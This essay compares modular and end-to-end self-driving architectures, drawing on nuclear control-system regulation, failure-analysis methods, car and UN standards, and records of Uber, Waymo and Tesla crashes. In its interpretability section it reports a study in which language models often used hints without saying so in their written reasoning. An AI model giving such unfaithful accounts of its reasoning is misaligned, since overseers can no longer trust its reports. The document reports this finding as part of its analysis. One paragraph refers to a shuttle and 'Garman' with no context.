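The French company AREVA designed the EPR reactor around two computer platforms. Teleperm XS, developed for the nuclear industry, ran the main protection system. SPPA-T2000, a conventional industrial platform, ran most of the normal controls and some of the backup protection. Sharing data between the platforms let the plant's systems coordinate but also created paths for a fault to spread.

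The British regulator, then part of the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), called the design "overly complex" in its letter *UK EPR Control and Instrumentation (C&I) Architecture* (April 2009). Its strongest objection was that systems in the lower safety classes could send commands to the protection system, for example to permit or block an action. British practice allowed data to flow only outwards from the protection system. HSE also noted that the same company had originally developed both platforms, and that one of the normal control systems used the same platform as the protection system.

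The letter then questioned the reliability figures. AREVA and EDF, the French utility that planned to build the reactor in Britain, claimed that the protection system would fail on no more than one in 100,000 of the occasions when the reactor needed it. For the backup they claimed one in 10,000. Treating the failures as independent, they multiplied the two:

10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁹.

Industry guidance normally limited any claim for a single computer-based system to 10⁻⁴. By the 3/ε rule, supporting a claim at that limit with 95 per cent confidence takes about 30,000 simulated emergencies without a failure. Supporting the claim for the protection system would take 300,000, and supporting the claim for the pair would take 3 billion. The claim for Sizewell B, an existing British plant, was only 10⁻⁷ for its most frequent faults, even though its second system did not use computers.

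HSE had good reason to doubt the claim of 10⁻⁹, because the figure would rise to 10⁻⁷ if just 1 per cent of the protection system's failures had a common cause.

In November 2009 the three regulators jointly criticised the "very high degree of complex interconnectivity" between the reactor's control and safety systems in the *Joint Regulatory Position Statement on the EPR Pressurised Water Reactor* (2009), which the French regulator, ASN, published. World Nuclear News' *Focus on EPR's systems* reports AREVA's reply that nobody had questioned the reactor's actual safety. That was a fair reading of the statement. The regulators had found that the reactor's makers could not show that the systems would fail independently, but they had not found a particular accident the reactor would fail to survive.

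### Three regulators and three sets of changes

The regulators worked together, but each country ended up with a different design.

| Country | Main changes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | One-way data links out of the protection system, a backup without computers, new displays and manual controls, lower reliability claims | Regulator closed the issue in November 2010 and later judged the control design suitable for construction |
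| France | A second copy of some backup protection functions on the nuclear platform | Regulator lifted its reservations in April 2012 |
| Finland | A separate analogue backup and clearer evidence of independence | Regulator approved the overall architecture in 2014, and the government licensed the plant in 2019 |

Britain obtained the most extensive changes. According to Nuclear Engineering International, one-way diodes would enforce the direction of the data links without relying on software. EDF and AREVA also agreed to assign important plant controls to a higher safety class. They lowered the reliability claims for both computer platforms and added the non-computer system to make up the difference. The Office for Nuclear Regulation's *GDA Step 4 and Close-out for Control and Instrumentation Assessment* (2013) concluded that these measures met the main concerns. The regulator had also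 asked the companies to justify a small number of hard-wired links into the protection system, and it was satisfied with their justification. Because the detailed design did not yet exist, it left further checks for each site.

In France, the dispute was over whether the industrial platform was good enough. IRSN (2010), the regulator's technical adviser, found that EDF had increased confidence in the platform but had not fully shown in time that it met the requirements. IRSN would accept it only with a backup on a platform that met nuclear standards. ASN (2010) then asked EDF to duplicate some of the protection functions on Teleperm XS, and ASN (2012) accepted the result at Flamanville. The duplication guards against a failure of the industrial platform, but it does not add a third kind of technology, as the British change does, so it offers less protection if both computer platforms fail.

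The Finnish regulator, STUK, had raised the issue first, in December 2008. HSE's letter already cited the hardware backup at Finland's Olkiluoto plant as evidence that such a system was practicable. STUK accepted the revised plans in 2010 but wanted the principles of independence defined more clearly, according to World Nuclear News' *Stuk requests more details on EPR systems*. Four years later it was still asking for evidence on the same point, according to the same outlet's *Regulator approves Olkiluoto I&C architecture*. By then the plant was about seven years late, and NucNet gives checking the documents for its digital controls as one of the reasons. The delay had other causes, but it shows that independence is much easier to design at the start than to demonstrate during construction.

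MDEP's *Common Positions on the EPR Instrumentation and Controls Design* (2020), a statement by five national regulators, attributes the differences between countries partly to national rules and partly to the preferences of customers and designers, so safety analysis does not explain all of them. The regulators agreed that simplicity was fundamental but admitted that nobody had an objective definition of it. So although reactor designers could add up the probabilities of failure, they had no comparable way to measure the complexity that a backup adds.

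They were more cautious about backups than the British changes might suggest. In practice, common-cause faults came mainly from incorrect maintenance or calibration, and less from design. A backup system gives technicians more equipment to calibrate, so adding one does not always make a plant safer. Garman's colleagues also doubted whether the fifth computer made the Shuttle safer.

### Applying the reactor rules to a car

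The limit on reliability claims is probably the easiest part of the EPR case to apply to learned systems. Nuclear regulators would not normally accept a figure better than 10⁻⁴ for one computer-based system, even when its makers had followed strict development standards. A company that claims better reliability for a neural network should need stronger evidence than those makers had.

The one-way rule needs some adjustment for cars, because a car's checker has to receive the path that the core proposes, while a reactor's protection system can work without any input from the normal controls. Engineers could design the checker to use that path only as something to test, and to rely on separate sensors to detect what is on the road. They could also prevent the core from resetting the checker or changing its limits. Waymo's core appears to supply some of the signals that its validation layer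 uses, which would be hard to reconcile with the British rule.

A reactor's protection system also has an easier job. It compares measurements such as temperature and pressure with fixed limits, and shutting down the reactor is usually the right first step, although the plant must still remove heat afterwards. A circuit without a computer can do much of this. A similar circuit in a car could brake for a strong radar echo directly ahead, but it could not tell a child from a litter bin or decide whether to swerve.

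Failures can also spread through shared power and cooling. The five regulators found that some lower-class systems in the original EPR design controlled the ventilation of higher-class equipment or drew power from its electrical supply. One-way data links would not have stopped a failure from spreading through either connection. A car's core and checker might also share a power supply or a cooling system. If a long, difficult drive overheated the computer, both could slow down at once, even if the engineers had carefully partitioned its memory and processor time.

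## Whether engineers can analyse, certify and repair each design

Nuclear regulators could object to particular data links in the EPR because its control systems had parts they could name. Safety engineers also rely on being able to name a system's parts. Their two standard methods for working out how a system might fail are easy to apply to the modular highway car and awkward to apply to a single network.

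### Two ways to look for failures

In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), engineers list the ways each part could fail and trace the effect of each failure on the whole system. They score each failure from 1 to 10 for severity (S), how often it occurs (O) and how hard it is to detect (D), then multiply the three scores to get a risk priority number. The four example rows below are for the highway car and use invented scores.

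| Module | Failure | Effect | S × O × D | Priority number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Steadily reports too long a gap | Car brakes late | 9 × 4 × 6 | 216 |
| Detection | Sends no reading | Planner slows the car | 4 × 5 × 1 | 20 |
| Planning | Chooses too high a speed for the gap | Car follows too closely | 8 × 2 × 4 | 64 |
| Control | Drops a braking command | Car does not brake | 10 × 2 × 2 | 40 |

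The steady error in the gap ranks highest because the planner's plausibility check would not detect it. The team might add a radar that can trigger emergency braking on its own.

Fault tree analysis (FTA) works downwards from the accident. Engineers ask which events could cause it, and join them with "or" if any one is enough and with "and" if they must happen together. With the radar in place, the car hits the vehicle ahead only if the main system fails to brake and the emergency brake fails too. The main system fails if the detector, the planner or the controller does. Suppose these three fail dangerously 6, 3 and 1 times in 100,000 hours, and the emergency brake fails on one in 1,000 of the occasions when the car needs it. If the failures are independent, the crash rate is

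(6 + 3 + 1) × 10⁻⁵ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁷ per hour.

Now suppose the main computer and the radar share a power supply that fails once in a million hours. That failure gets its own branch directly under the accident, and the total rises to 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ per hour. The shared supply accounts for about 91% of the risk, so the team should probably fix it before improving the detector.

Both methods can miss accidents in which no part breaks. Ullrich and colleagues compare a highway with a street where school has just let out. A perception module may find similar free space ahead in both scenes, but the car can safely treat all of it as drivable only on the highway. An engineer who checks each module separately may find no fault.

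### When the parts are layers

An engineer who treats each layer of a network such as PilotNet as a part cannot write down what a failure of that layer would look like, because one layer may pass thousands of numbers to the next and no specification defines what any of them should be. If the engineer instead treats the whole network as one part, the FMEA has a row for "wrong steering command" with no useful entry under its cause, and the fault tree has a single box.

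A fault tree needs events that either happen or don't, but a neural network can fail because of several small shifts in its internal values. Suppose a late layer triggers braking when 0.6*a* + 0.5*b* is greater than 1, where *a* and *b* come from earlier layers and are both 1 in a clear view of a stopped lorry. The sum is 1.1, and the car brakes. If glare lowers *a* to 0.9, the sum is 1.04. If dirt on the lens lowers *b* to 0.85, it is 1.025. The car brakes in either case, but with both glare and dirt the sum is 0.965 and it does not. An engineer could define events for this example by setting limits on *a* and *b*, but a real layer has far too many numbers for that, and the next round of training may change what they mean.

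*HySAFE-AI* (Pitale, Frtunikj and colleagues, 2025) gives three general reasons why the methods work poorly on neural networks. A network's performance drifts statistically rather than switching from working to broken. Its millions of parameters interact without a clear chain of cause and effect. Its behaviour also depends on the sequence of inputs and on the surroundings, while the methods assume that it stays stable. These objections also apply inside a learned detector in a modular car, but the detector outputs a distance in metres, which engineers can analyse without examining the network's internals.

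### What HySAFE-AI does with a single network

*HySAFE-AI* was written by five employees of NVIDIA, which sells computers and software for self-driving cars. It proposes adapting both methods so that they still work on large driving networks. The main condition is that the analyst can see how the network is built, even if nobody can follow its reasoning. The analyst then divides it into blocks, such as the encoder that compresses the camera images and the planner that outputs a path, and looks for failures in each one.

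For FMEA, they connect analysts' traditional prompts, such as "incorrect value" and "missing value", to failures typical of AI. For example, a hallucination is an incorrect value, such as a car detecting a pedestrian who doesn't exist. For FTA, they replace the single box with paths through the blocks, so that a wrong forecast of another car's motion has its own place in the tree.

The case study covers a reference design on paper that combines parts of two research models, GenAD and Wayve's GAIA-2. Five of the case study's eight rows appear here. Some blocks use quantization, which saves memory by storing numbers at reduced precision but can introduce errors.

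| Part | Failure | Proposed remedy | S × O × D before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denoiser, at reduced precision | Phantom pedestrians | Monitor the network's uncertainty | 9 × 7 × 4 = 252 | 63 |
| Attention over time | Wrong forecast of traffic in bad weather | Check that forecasts are consistent | 9 × 7 × 4 = 252 | 63 |
| Training data | No e-scooters or other new road users | Collect new cases and update the model | 9 × 6 × 4 = 216 | 54 |
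| Feature extractor, at reduced precision | Missed road edges in unusual light | Simulate the lower precision in training | 10 × 5 × 3 = 150 | 50 |
| Path planner | 90-degree turn at highway speed | Check paths against physics | 10 × 5 × 3 = 150 | 50 |

The method's list is more useful than knowing only that the network fails. For example, a simple physical check can reject the turn at highway speed, whatever caused it.

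The improvement in the scores is much less convincing. Pitale and colleagues based the scores on expert judgement and report no test of the remedies. In all eight rows, severity and occurrence stay the same, and the whole improvement comes from lowering the detection score to 1, the best possible. Some of these detection scores seem wrong even by the method's own definitions. Simulating lower precision in training should make errors rarer, which would lower the occurrence score, but it doesn't help anyone notice an error when it happens. An uncertainty monitor justifies a detection score of 1 only if the network is nearly always uncertain when it is wrong, which the paper does not show.

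The case study also doesn't show that the list of failures is complete, and it describes the list as partial. A fair test would be to give the method to analysts who don't know a network's record, then compare their list with the failures the network later had.

The remedies also change the design by adding a "Policy Monitor" that looks for unfamiliar inputs and uncertain predictions, a "Safety Evaluator" that applies rules and physics, and an arbitrator that picks a path both have accepted. In the fault tree, accidents that one failure could cause now need two or more. The analysis therefore starts with a single network and ends by recommending a learned core with separate checkers. These additions require more computing and could slow the car's response, according to the paper. The benefit of requiring two failures also depends on the monitor and the network failing independently, which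 is doubtful for an input that makes the network confidently wrong.

### Replacing a detector or retraining a network

When the modular highway car measures a 40-metre gap as 60 metres, engineers can use its log to trace the error to the detector. They can then collect images of similar lorries, retrain the detector, repeat its tests with the rangefinder and check the whole car. With a single network, they have to guess which examples would correct the behaviour. In *Has Waymo Gone End-to-End AI?*, Yoshida quotes Mauricio Muñoz, a research engineer at AI Sweden, who calls finding the fault in an end-to-end system "just short of impossible". Muñoz says it is hard to tell which part of the training data is causing the malfunction.

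Retraining can also break things that worked. Suppose a network handles 99,000 of 100,000 test scenes correctly, and 99,200 after retraining. Retraining may have corrected 200 scenes and broken none, or corrected 700 and broken 500. The overall score is the same in both cases, but in the second the car may no longer stop at a junction it used to handle well. Engineers can catch this by comparing the two versions scene by scene, but only for scenes in their test set.

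Repairs to hand-written code can also introduce faults. In *How Do Fixes Become Bugs?* (2011), Yin, Yuan and colleagues examined repairs to Linux, two other open-source operating systems and a commercial one. At least 15 to 24 per cent of the sampled fixes for bugs found after release were incorrect, as were 39 per cent of fixes for bugs that depend on the timing of parallel tasks. These systems have many separately testable parts, so dividing software into parts does not make repairs reliable. It does let engineers read exactly what a repair changed, which is much harder when training has adjusted millions of weights.

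A more serious problem for modular designs is that learned modules can be entangled. *Fixes That Fail* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2021) showed that improving one learned model can make a system worse, even after engineers retrain the models that depend on it. This happened in a realistic system that used stereo cameras to detect cars and pedestrians.

Suppose a new detector in the highway car reduces the average gap error from 1.5 metres to 1 metre. It might become much more accurate at short range but slightly worse beyond 100 metres, where there are fewer vehicles. If the planner needs the distant readings to brake in time, the car now drives worse. Retraining the planner cannot restore information that the detector no longer provides. A specification with separate limits for each range would catch this case, but engineers would have to know in advance that range matters.

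Modular designs are easier to repair, but by less than Mobileye's executives suggested. Engineers can find the faulty part faster and test its replacement with less effort. They still have to test the complete car afterwards, and they can assume less about what else has changed when more of its modules are learned.

Nobody has a good rule for how small a change to a self-driving system must be for its earlier miles to still count as safety evidence. Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon and an expert on self-driving car safety, told Yoshida that a Waymo car rebuilt around end-to-end learning would be a completely different vehicle. He called any claim that its earlier safety data carried over "really suspect". He was talking about a new architecture, and one round of retraining is a smaller change.

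Some developers may not control when the model changes. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that many AI products depend on a model that another company maintains and may update without notice. A traditional safety case assumes that engineers can freeze the approved version. Putting the outside model in its own module would not solve this unless the contract also fixed the version.

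### Whether interpretability closes the gap

If researchers could read a network's internal workings, engineers might not need module boundaries to find faults. Researchers have made considerable progress on this since 2025, though much of the best-known work is on language models.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic traced the intermediate steps between a question and a model's answer. They could check a proposed step by suppressing it and seeing whether the answer changed. A similar method might show that a self-driving car brakes for the brake lights ahead and ignores the red traffic light beyond them, and engineers would then know what recordings to collect. But the researchers' method gave them satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then it captured only part of what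 the model was doing.

Engineers can also have the network generate explanations of its decisions, which is easier but less reliable. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues, also at Anthropic, put hints in questions and checked whether models that used a hint mentioned it in their written reasoning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek's R1 39 per cent. Driving networks may behave differently, but Tesla's plain-language explanations are also outputs of the network, and a sensible explanation is weak evidence about why the car braked.

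Yoshida reports that Mathias Pillin, technology chief of Bosch's mobility business, presented a system with blocks for perception, fusion and planning that engineers can also train end to end. The interfaces between the blocks adapt during training. When an audience member asked how interpretable those interfaces were, Pillin gave no clear answer. Koopman wants a middle layer that people can "wiretap", and said no company had published details of one.

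These methods probably help most with diagnosis, because they can suggest what caused a particular bad braking event. Certification is harder because the engineer has to make a case that covers every scene in the operational design domain, including those that nobody has recorded. An explanation of why the network braked correctly for one lorry is little evidence of how it will respond to the next. Until the tools can support claims about whole classes of scenes, they reduce the gap in repair more than the gap in certification.

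### What the car standards require

ISO 26262, the main standard for electrical and electronic safety in road vehicles, gives each hazard a level from A to D, with D the strictest. The level depends on how severe the harm could be, how often the car is in a situation where it could happen, and whether the driver could control it. Engineers may then split a safety requirement between independent parts, which lets them develop one or both to a lower level. A level D requirement can become

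- B and B,
- C and A, or
- D and ordinary quality management, with no safety level for the second part.

The last option suits a learned core with a checker. Engineers could develop the checker to level D and the network under ordinary quality management. But each part must be able to meet the original requirement on its own, and the team must show that no shared cause will make both fail. A checker that gets its list of vehicles from the core would not qualify, nor would two copies of one network.

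The standard does not require a car to be modular, because splitting is optional. It does recommend small software components with narrow interfaces and few interdependencies, and no other rule here comes closer to recommending an architecture. A single network can benefit from splitting only if engineers add something independent alongside it.

ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, but a network that misidentifies an unusual trailer may be working as designed. A companion standard, ISO 21448, covers that kind of limitation. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, adds requirements for AI in road vehicles. Pitale and colleagues report that it requires safety analysis in every phase of development but offers only non-binding guidance on applying existing methods to AI. They think no current standard adequately covers very large general models.

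*The Missing Link to Safe AI Homologation* (Locherer, Kordovan and colleagues, 2026) notes that ISO/PAS 8800 and UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, both require a safety case. UL 4600 lists the topics the case must address and leaves the design to the manufacturer. Both published standards are voluntary unless a law or a customer's contract makes them binding.

A safety case for a learned system also needs monitoring after the car goes on sale. Locherer and colleagues describe safety performance indicators, which measure whether a claim in the case still holds. For a system that detects people, an indicator could raise an alarm when the system misses the same person in five successive frames. In a modular car, that alarm concerns one claim about one part. A single network that doesn't output a list of detected people would need a cruder indicator, such as how often the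 car brakes very hard.

### The first global rules for automated driving

On 24 June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted identical rules for automated driving under two treaties, one from 1958 and one from 1998. The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports that more than half of the 62 parties to the 1958 treaty voted, all in favour. Under that treaty, a car approved in one country can go on sale in the others without further checks. The United States, Canada and China voted for the rules under the 1998 treaty, which has no mutual recognition of approvals.

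The rules centre on the safety case. According to a meeting report on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation, the rules rely more on this case, the manufacturer's safety management and on-road monitoring than on pass/fail tests. UN News (2026) reports that the safety management system must be audited and that manufacturers must show that their test environments, including simulators, are credible.

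The law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) found that the draft rules set no numerical performance limits and require no particular technology. One provision is simply that the system's driving "shall not cause a collision". Siddartha Khastgir, who works on the safety of automated driving, also calls the rules technology neutral in the University of Warwick's *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026).

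A single network could therefore win approval, but its maker would have to persuade an authority that the risk is not unreasonable, without a numerical target to meet. What counts as enough evidence is still unsettled, so two authorities could presumably reach different conclusions about the same network. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) describes guidance on evidence requirements as a draft, due back before the working party in September 2026.

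The 1958 version is not yet law. In a notice dated 30 July 2026, the United Nations gave the parties six months to object. The regulation takes effect at the end of that period unless more than a fifth of the 62 parties, or at least 13, object. That seems unlikely after the unanimous vote, so the rules should come into force at the end of January 2027.

Under the 1998 version, each country decides through its own process whether to adopt all or part of the text, according to *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) from NHTSA, the American road safety regulator. Sidley thinks the United States almost certainly will not copy the text into its regulations, because American law requires vehicle standards to be specific and objective and lets makers certify their own cars. The European Union already has approval rules for fully automated vehicles. They include performance requirements and tests,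 and the maker must also submit documents demonstrating that the system is free of unreasonable risk.

### Aircraft and machinery

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published the second issue of its non-binding guidance on machine learning in March 2024. It covers systems that assist people or work alongside them, but not more autonomous ones. EASA expects developers to define the operating conditions for each learned part, manage its training data and verify the trained model before integrating it into the aircraft. This approach assumes that the learned part has its own requirements, but it doesn't rule out a large network. If nobody can explain the model well enough, the guidance allows other measures, such as monitoring the model, to reduce the remaining risk.

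For factory machines, the EU Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027. Locherer and colleagues explain that a safety component based on machine learning, such as a camera system that stops a robot arm when someone comes near, will need assessment by an independent, state-authorised body. That body can examine a sample of the product, each individual unit, or the maker's quality system. Conventional safety components can often avoid outside assessment if they follow recognised standards. The law requires outside assessment for components with "self-evolving behaviour" but does not define the phrase, so it is unclear whether the requirement covers a network that stops learning before it leaves the factory.

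The EU's AI Act classes such components as high-risk and adds duties on data, documentation and risk management. An assessor may also need access to the training data and the model, and can ask for more evidence. These duties do not apply yet, because *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amendment moved the high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028. Locherer and colleagues wrote before that amendment, so their way of combining the two laws may no longer be exact.

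| Rule | What it prescribes about architecture | What it mainly requires | Status in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Recommends small, loosely connected software parts; splitting requirements is optional | Evidence against dangerous malfunctions | Published, voluntary |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Nothing specific | Safety case and analysis in every phase | Published, voluntary |
| UL 4600 | Nothing specific | Safety case | Published, voluntary |
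| UN regulation on automated driving | Nothing specific | Safety case, audited management, monitoring | Not yet in force |
| EASA guidance | Learned part needs its own requirements | Controlled data, training and verification | Published, not binding |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Nothing specific | Outside assessment of learned safety components | Applies from 20 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | Nothing specific | Risk management, data controls, documentation | Postponed to 2027 and 2028 |

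A modular design may still be easier to get approved. Locherer and colleagues, two of whom work for the sensor maker ifm, want a safety case whose claims an assessor can examine one at a time, without testing the complete system. Such claims are easier to make for the modular highway car than for a single network. Locherer and colleagues also warn of a possible shortage of authorised bodies for AI safety components, so the maker of either design may have to wait for an assessor.

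## What crashes and driving tests show

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's software was broadly modular. One stage detected and classified objects, another predicted where each would go, and a third planned the car's path. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) obtained the car's records for the whole trip, so investigators could trace the failure from stage to stage.

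### How Uber's car lost track of a pedestrian

NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) lists what the software determined about the pedestrian as the car approached her at about 44 miles an hour.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
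| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane to the left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between stationary and the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The software never classified her as a pedestrian, because its design did not allow for people crossing outside a crosswalk. The label changes did more harm, because after each one the prediction stage stopped using the object's earlier positions. Without them it could not estimate her speed, so it usually treated her as stationary. When a label lasted long enough to accumulate some history, the software assumed she was travelling along her lane, as vehicles and bicycles normally do.

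At an ordinary walking pace of 1.4 metres a second, a person covers about 5.5 metres in 3.9 seconds, which is more than the width of a lane. Software that had kept the pedestrian's earlier positions could have used them to predict that she would enter the car's path. The car was 74 metres away at the start of those 3.9 seconds, and braking at 2.7 metres per second squared would have stopped it in time.

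When the software detected an emergency, 1.2 seconds before impact, the car was about 22 metres from the pedestrian. Uber had limited automatic braking to 7 metres per second squared, at which the car needed 27 metres to stop. Police estimated that the car could brake at 0.92 *g* on that road, which would have stopped it in about 21 metres if the brakes had acted at once. Uber's software instead delayed braking for one second to prevent violent reactions to false alarms. It then sounded an alarm and began to slow the car gently, because Uber had not designed it to brake hard to make an unavoidable crash less severe. The car hit her at 39 miles an hour.

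Tesla's engineers could fairly cite this crash in their argument about interfaces. The sensors detected the woman in plenty of time, and radar estimated her speed at first contact, but the planner received her as a stationary object outside the car's path. A jointly trained network might have learned to keep track of her movement however it classified her. It might also have failed if its training data included few people wheeling bicycles across a road at night. Uber's test cars had driven that route about 50,000 times before the crash.

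The aftermath of the crash supports modular design, because investigators could identify the rule that discarded her history, and Uber changed it. Fortune (2019) reports that Uber told the NTSB its revised software would have begun controlled braking more than four seconds before the original impact. That is Uber's own claim about a scene it already knew, so it is weak evidence of how the software would respond to the next unusual pedestrian.

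The car also had Volvo's emergency braking system, which could detect pedestrians and could have acted as a check on Uber's software. Uber switched it off whenever its own software was driving, partly because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and partly because the brakes could not prioritize between commands from both. In Volvo's simulations of 20 variations of the woman's walk, its system avoided her in 17 and cut the impact speed below 10 miles an hour in the other three. Volvo assumed perfect sensors, so the real result might have been worse. Uber later made Volvo's system available alongside its own, which the NTSB considered an added layer of safety.

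The NTSB named the human operator, not the software, as the probable cause. She had looked down towards her phone 23 times in the three minutes before the crash. The NTSB also blamed Uber's safety culture for inadequate risk assessment and supervision. The crash is an example of how a modular design can fail, but one crash isn't enough to compare how often modular and other designs fail.

### Waymo's crash rates

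Waymo's hybrid has the largest published record of driverless driving. Waymo counts 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026 in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. It compares its crashes, regardless of fault, with those of human drivers in the same places. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), funded by American car insurers, made a separate comparison over about 50 million miles from 2021 to 2024. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates from the IIHS study.

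| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers | Reduction | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death (Waymo) | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 85 to 99% |
| Any injury (Waymo) | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 79 to 85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle (Waymo) | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 77 to 85% |
| Serious enough to report to police (IIHS) | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% | 60 to 76% |

The intervals here come from a simple Poisson calculation on the number of crashes. They are wide for serious injuries because the published rates imply only about three such crashes, against 58 expected. The calculation treats the human rate as exact, so the intervals don't account for mistakes in the human benchmark, which are probably a larger problem than chance.

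Peer-reviewed journals have published the methods behind Waymo's figures and a 2024 comparison covering 7.1 million miles, but Waymo produces the regular updates itself. Drivers don't report many minor injury crashes to the police, so Waymo raises the human injury rate to allow for the estimated 32 per cent that go unreported. Without that correction, the human rate would be about 2.6, and Waymo's would still be roughly 74 per cent lower.

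The results also depend on where the cars drive. Waymo's injury rate is slightly higher in San Francisco than in Phoenix, at 0.67 against 0.56. But it reports a much larreduction in San Francisco, 90 per cent against 71, because the human benchmark there is more than three times as high. Waymo weights that benchmark towards the parts of each city where its cars drive most. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) found only a 35 per cent reduction in San Francisco and, on a small sample, a rate 4 per cent higher than human drivers' in Austin. The IIHS figures cover earlier years and include crashes without injuries, so they don't contradict Waymo's, but they are a reason not to rely on any one city's percentage.

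Waymo acknowledges that it does not adjust its benchmark for the time of day, although crashes are more frequent late at night. The benchmark also covers all local drivers, including drunk drivers, and cars of any age. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports that critics object that comparing robotaxis with this average may mainly show the value of automatic emergency braking.

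Empty cars can lower the number of injuries, but they probably explain only a small part of the difference. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports that nearly half of Waymo's miles in California carry no passenger, while a human-driven car always has someone inside who could be hurt. However, crashes that set off an airbag fell by the same 82 per cent, and those depend much less on how many people are in the car.

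Waymo's record is still too short to judge its death rate. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* notes that Waymo does not yet have enough miles to assess fatal crashes separately from serious ones. Its 271 million miles are close to the 275 million that RAND calculated a car would have to drive without a death to match the national rate. But *Data*, an Arizona news report, describes a crash in September 2025 in which a motorcyclist hit the back of a Waymo, fell into the road and died after being struck by another car. Even with one death in 271 million miles, the true rate could be as high as 1.75 per 100 million miles, compared with a national rate of about 1.09. This calculation includes the death regardless of fault, and the Waymo may have done nothing wrong.

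Together, the figures are good evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people per mile than the mix of drivers around them. They show that a hybrid can perform well on city streets, but a modular car or a single network with Waymo's sensors might have done as well or better.

### School buses, closed lanes and hand signals

Waymo's recalls concern rarer mistakes, many of which cause no crash and so don't appear in the injury rates.

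In December 2025 Waymo recalled more than 3,000 cars because they could drive past school buses that had their red lights flashing. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that schools in Austin had documented 19 violations, including one in which a car stopped and then drove on while a student was crossing. Waymo said every affected car had received its software fix by November 2025, but most of the violations came after that. On 9 November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the fix had worked. Waymo says it has received no citations since March.

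Waymo's published crash comparison leaves out freeways, where a separate problem arose. In May 2026 the company paused freeway service in Phoenix and other cities to improve how its cars handled construction sites. It later resumed freeway driving, and AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* counts eleven incidents involving closed lanes between 1 October and 9 November. California then barred Waymo's cars from its freeways, and the company stopped using freeways nationwide. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* says that Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed lanes but was still working on a remedy. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) says that the recall over closed lanes and another filed with it covered all 4,488 of Waymo's driverless vehicles.

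The other recall followed a crash on 8 May. An officer directing traffic signalled a Waymo to stop, and it did. Passing vehicles then hid the officer, the junction looked clear, and the car moved forward and hit another vehicle. AutoSpies takes this account from Waymo's filing. In both this crash and the Tempe crash, the car apparently failed to act on something it had already detected. Waymo's engineers train the parts of its core together, so joint training does not seem to guarantee that a car will retain important observations. Waymo finished updating its fleet for this fault on 6 November.

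Waymo's checker is supposed to test paths against traffic laws, but it did not prevent the school bus violations. It may have lacked a suitable rule for buses, or it may have received a wrong description of the lights or stop arm. NHTSA will investigate the causes. The freeway and school bus cases show that repairs to a hybrid may not work the first time.

NHTSA and the NTSB are separately investigating a January 2026 crash in which a Waymo struck a child near a school in Santa Monica. The crash alone does not show a software fault, since a careful driver can also hit a child who runs into the road.

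### Tesla's record under supervision

Most public information about Tesla's automated driving concerns cars with a person responsible for supervising them. Miller's *Seeing Like a Sedan* describes the situation in late 2025. Tesla's Full Self-Driving software required a driver ready to take over at any moment. The robotaxi service Tesla launched in Austin in June 2025 had a safety monitor in the passenger seat and covered about 245 square miles. Elon Musk had said the monitors would be gone by the end of the year.

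Miller also describes two fatal crashes in Florida, in 2016 and 2019, in which Teslas using the simpler Autopilot system hit the sides of white lorries crossing the road. In October 2024 NHTSA opened an investigation into whether Full Self-Driving could detect poor visibility and respond properly. The investigation covered about 2.4 million cars and followed four crashes in sun glare, fog or dust, one of which killed a pedestrian in Arizona in November 2023.

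Miller reasonably considers these crashes evidence of the limits of cameras, but they are poor evidence about single networks. Tesla released its first fully end-to-end version in 2024, after all three fatal crashes. A modular car that relied on the same cameras could have missed the same lorries.

Tesla's claim that its software makes driving about twice as safe has a different weakness, because the result depends on both the software and the driver. If the software makes a dangerous mistake once in 1,000 hours and the driver catches 99 out of 100, the pair crashes once in 100,000 hours. That rate looks fairly good, but the car would crash 100 times as often by itself. IIHS warns that supervising the software can also make drivers less attentive, and the operator in Tempe is an extreme example.

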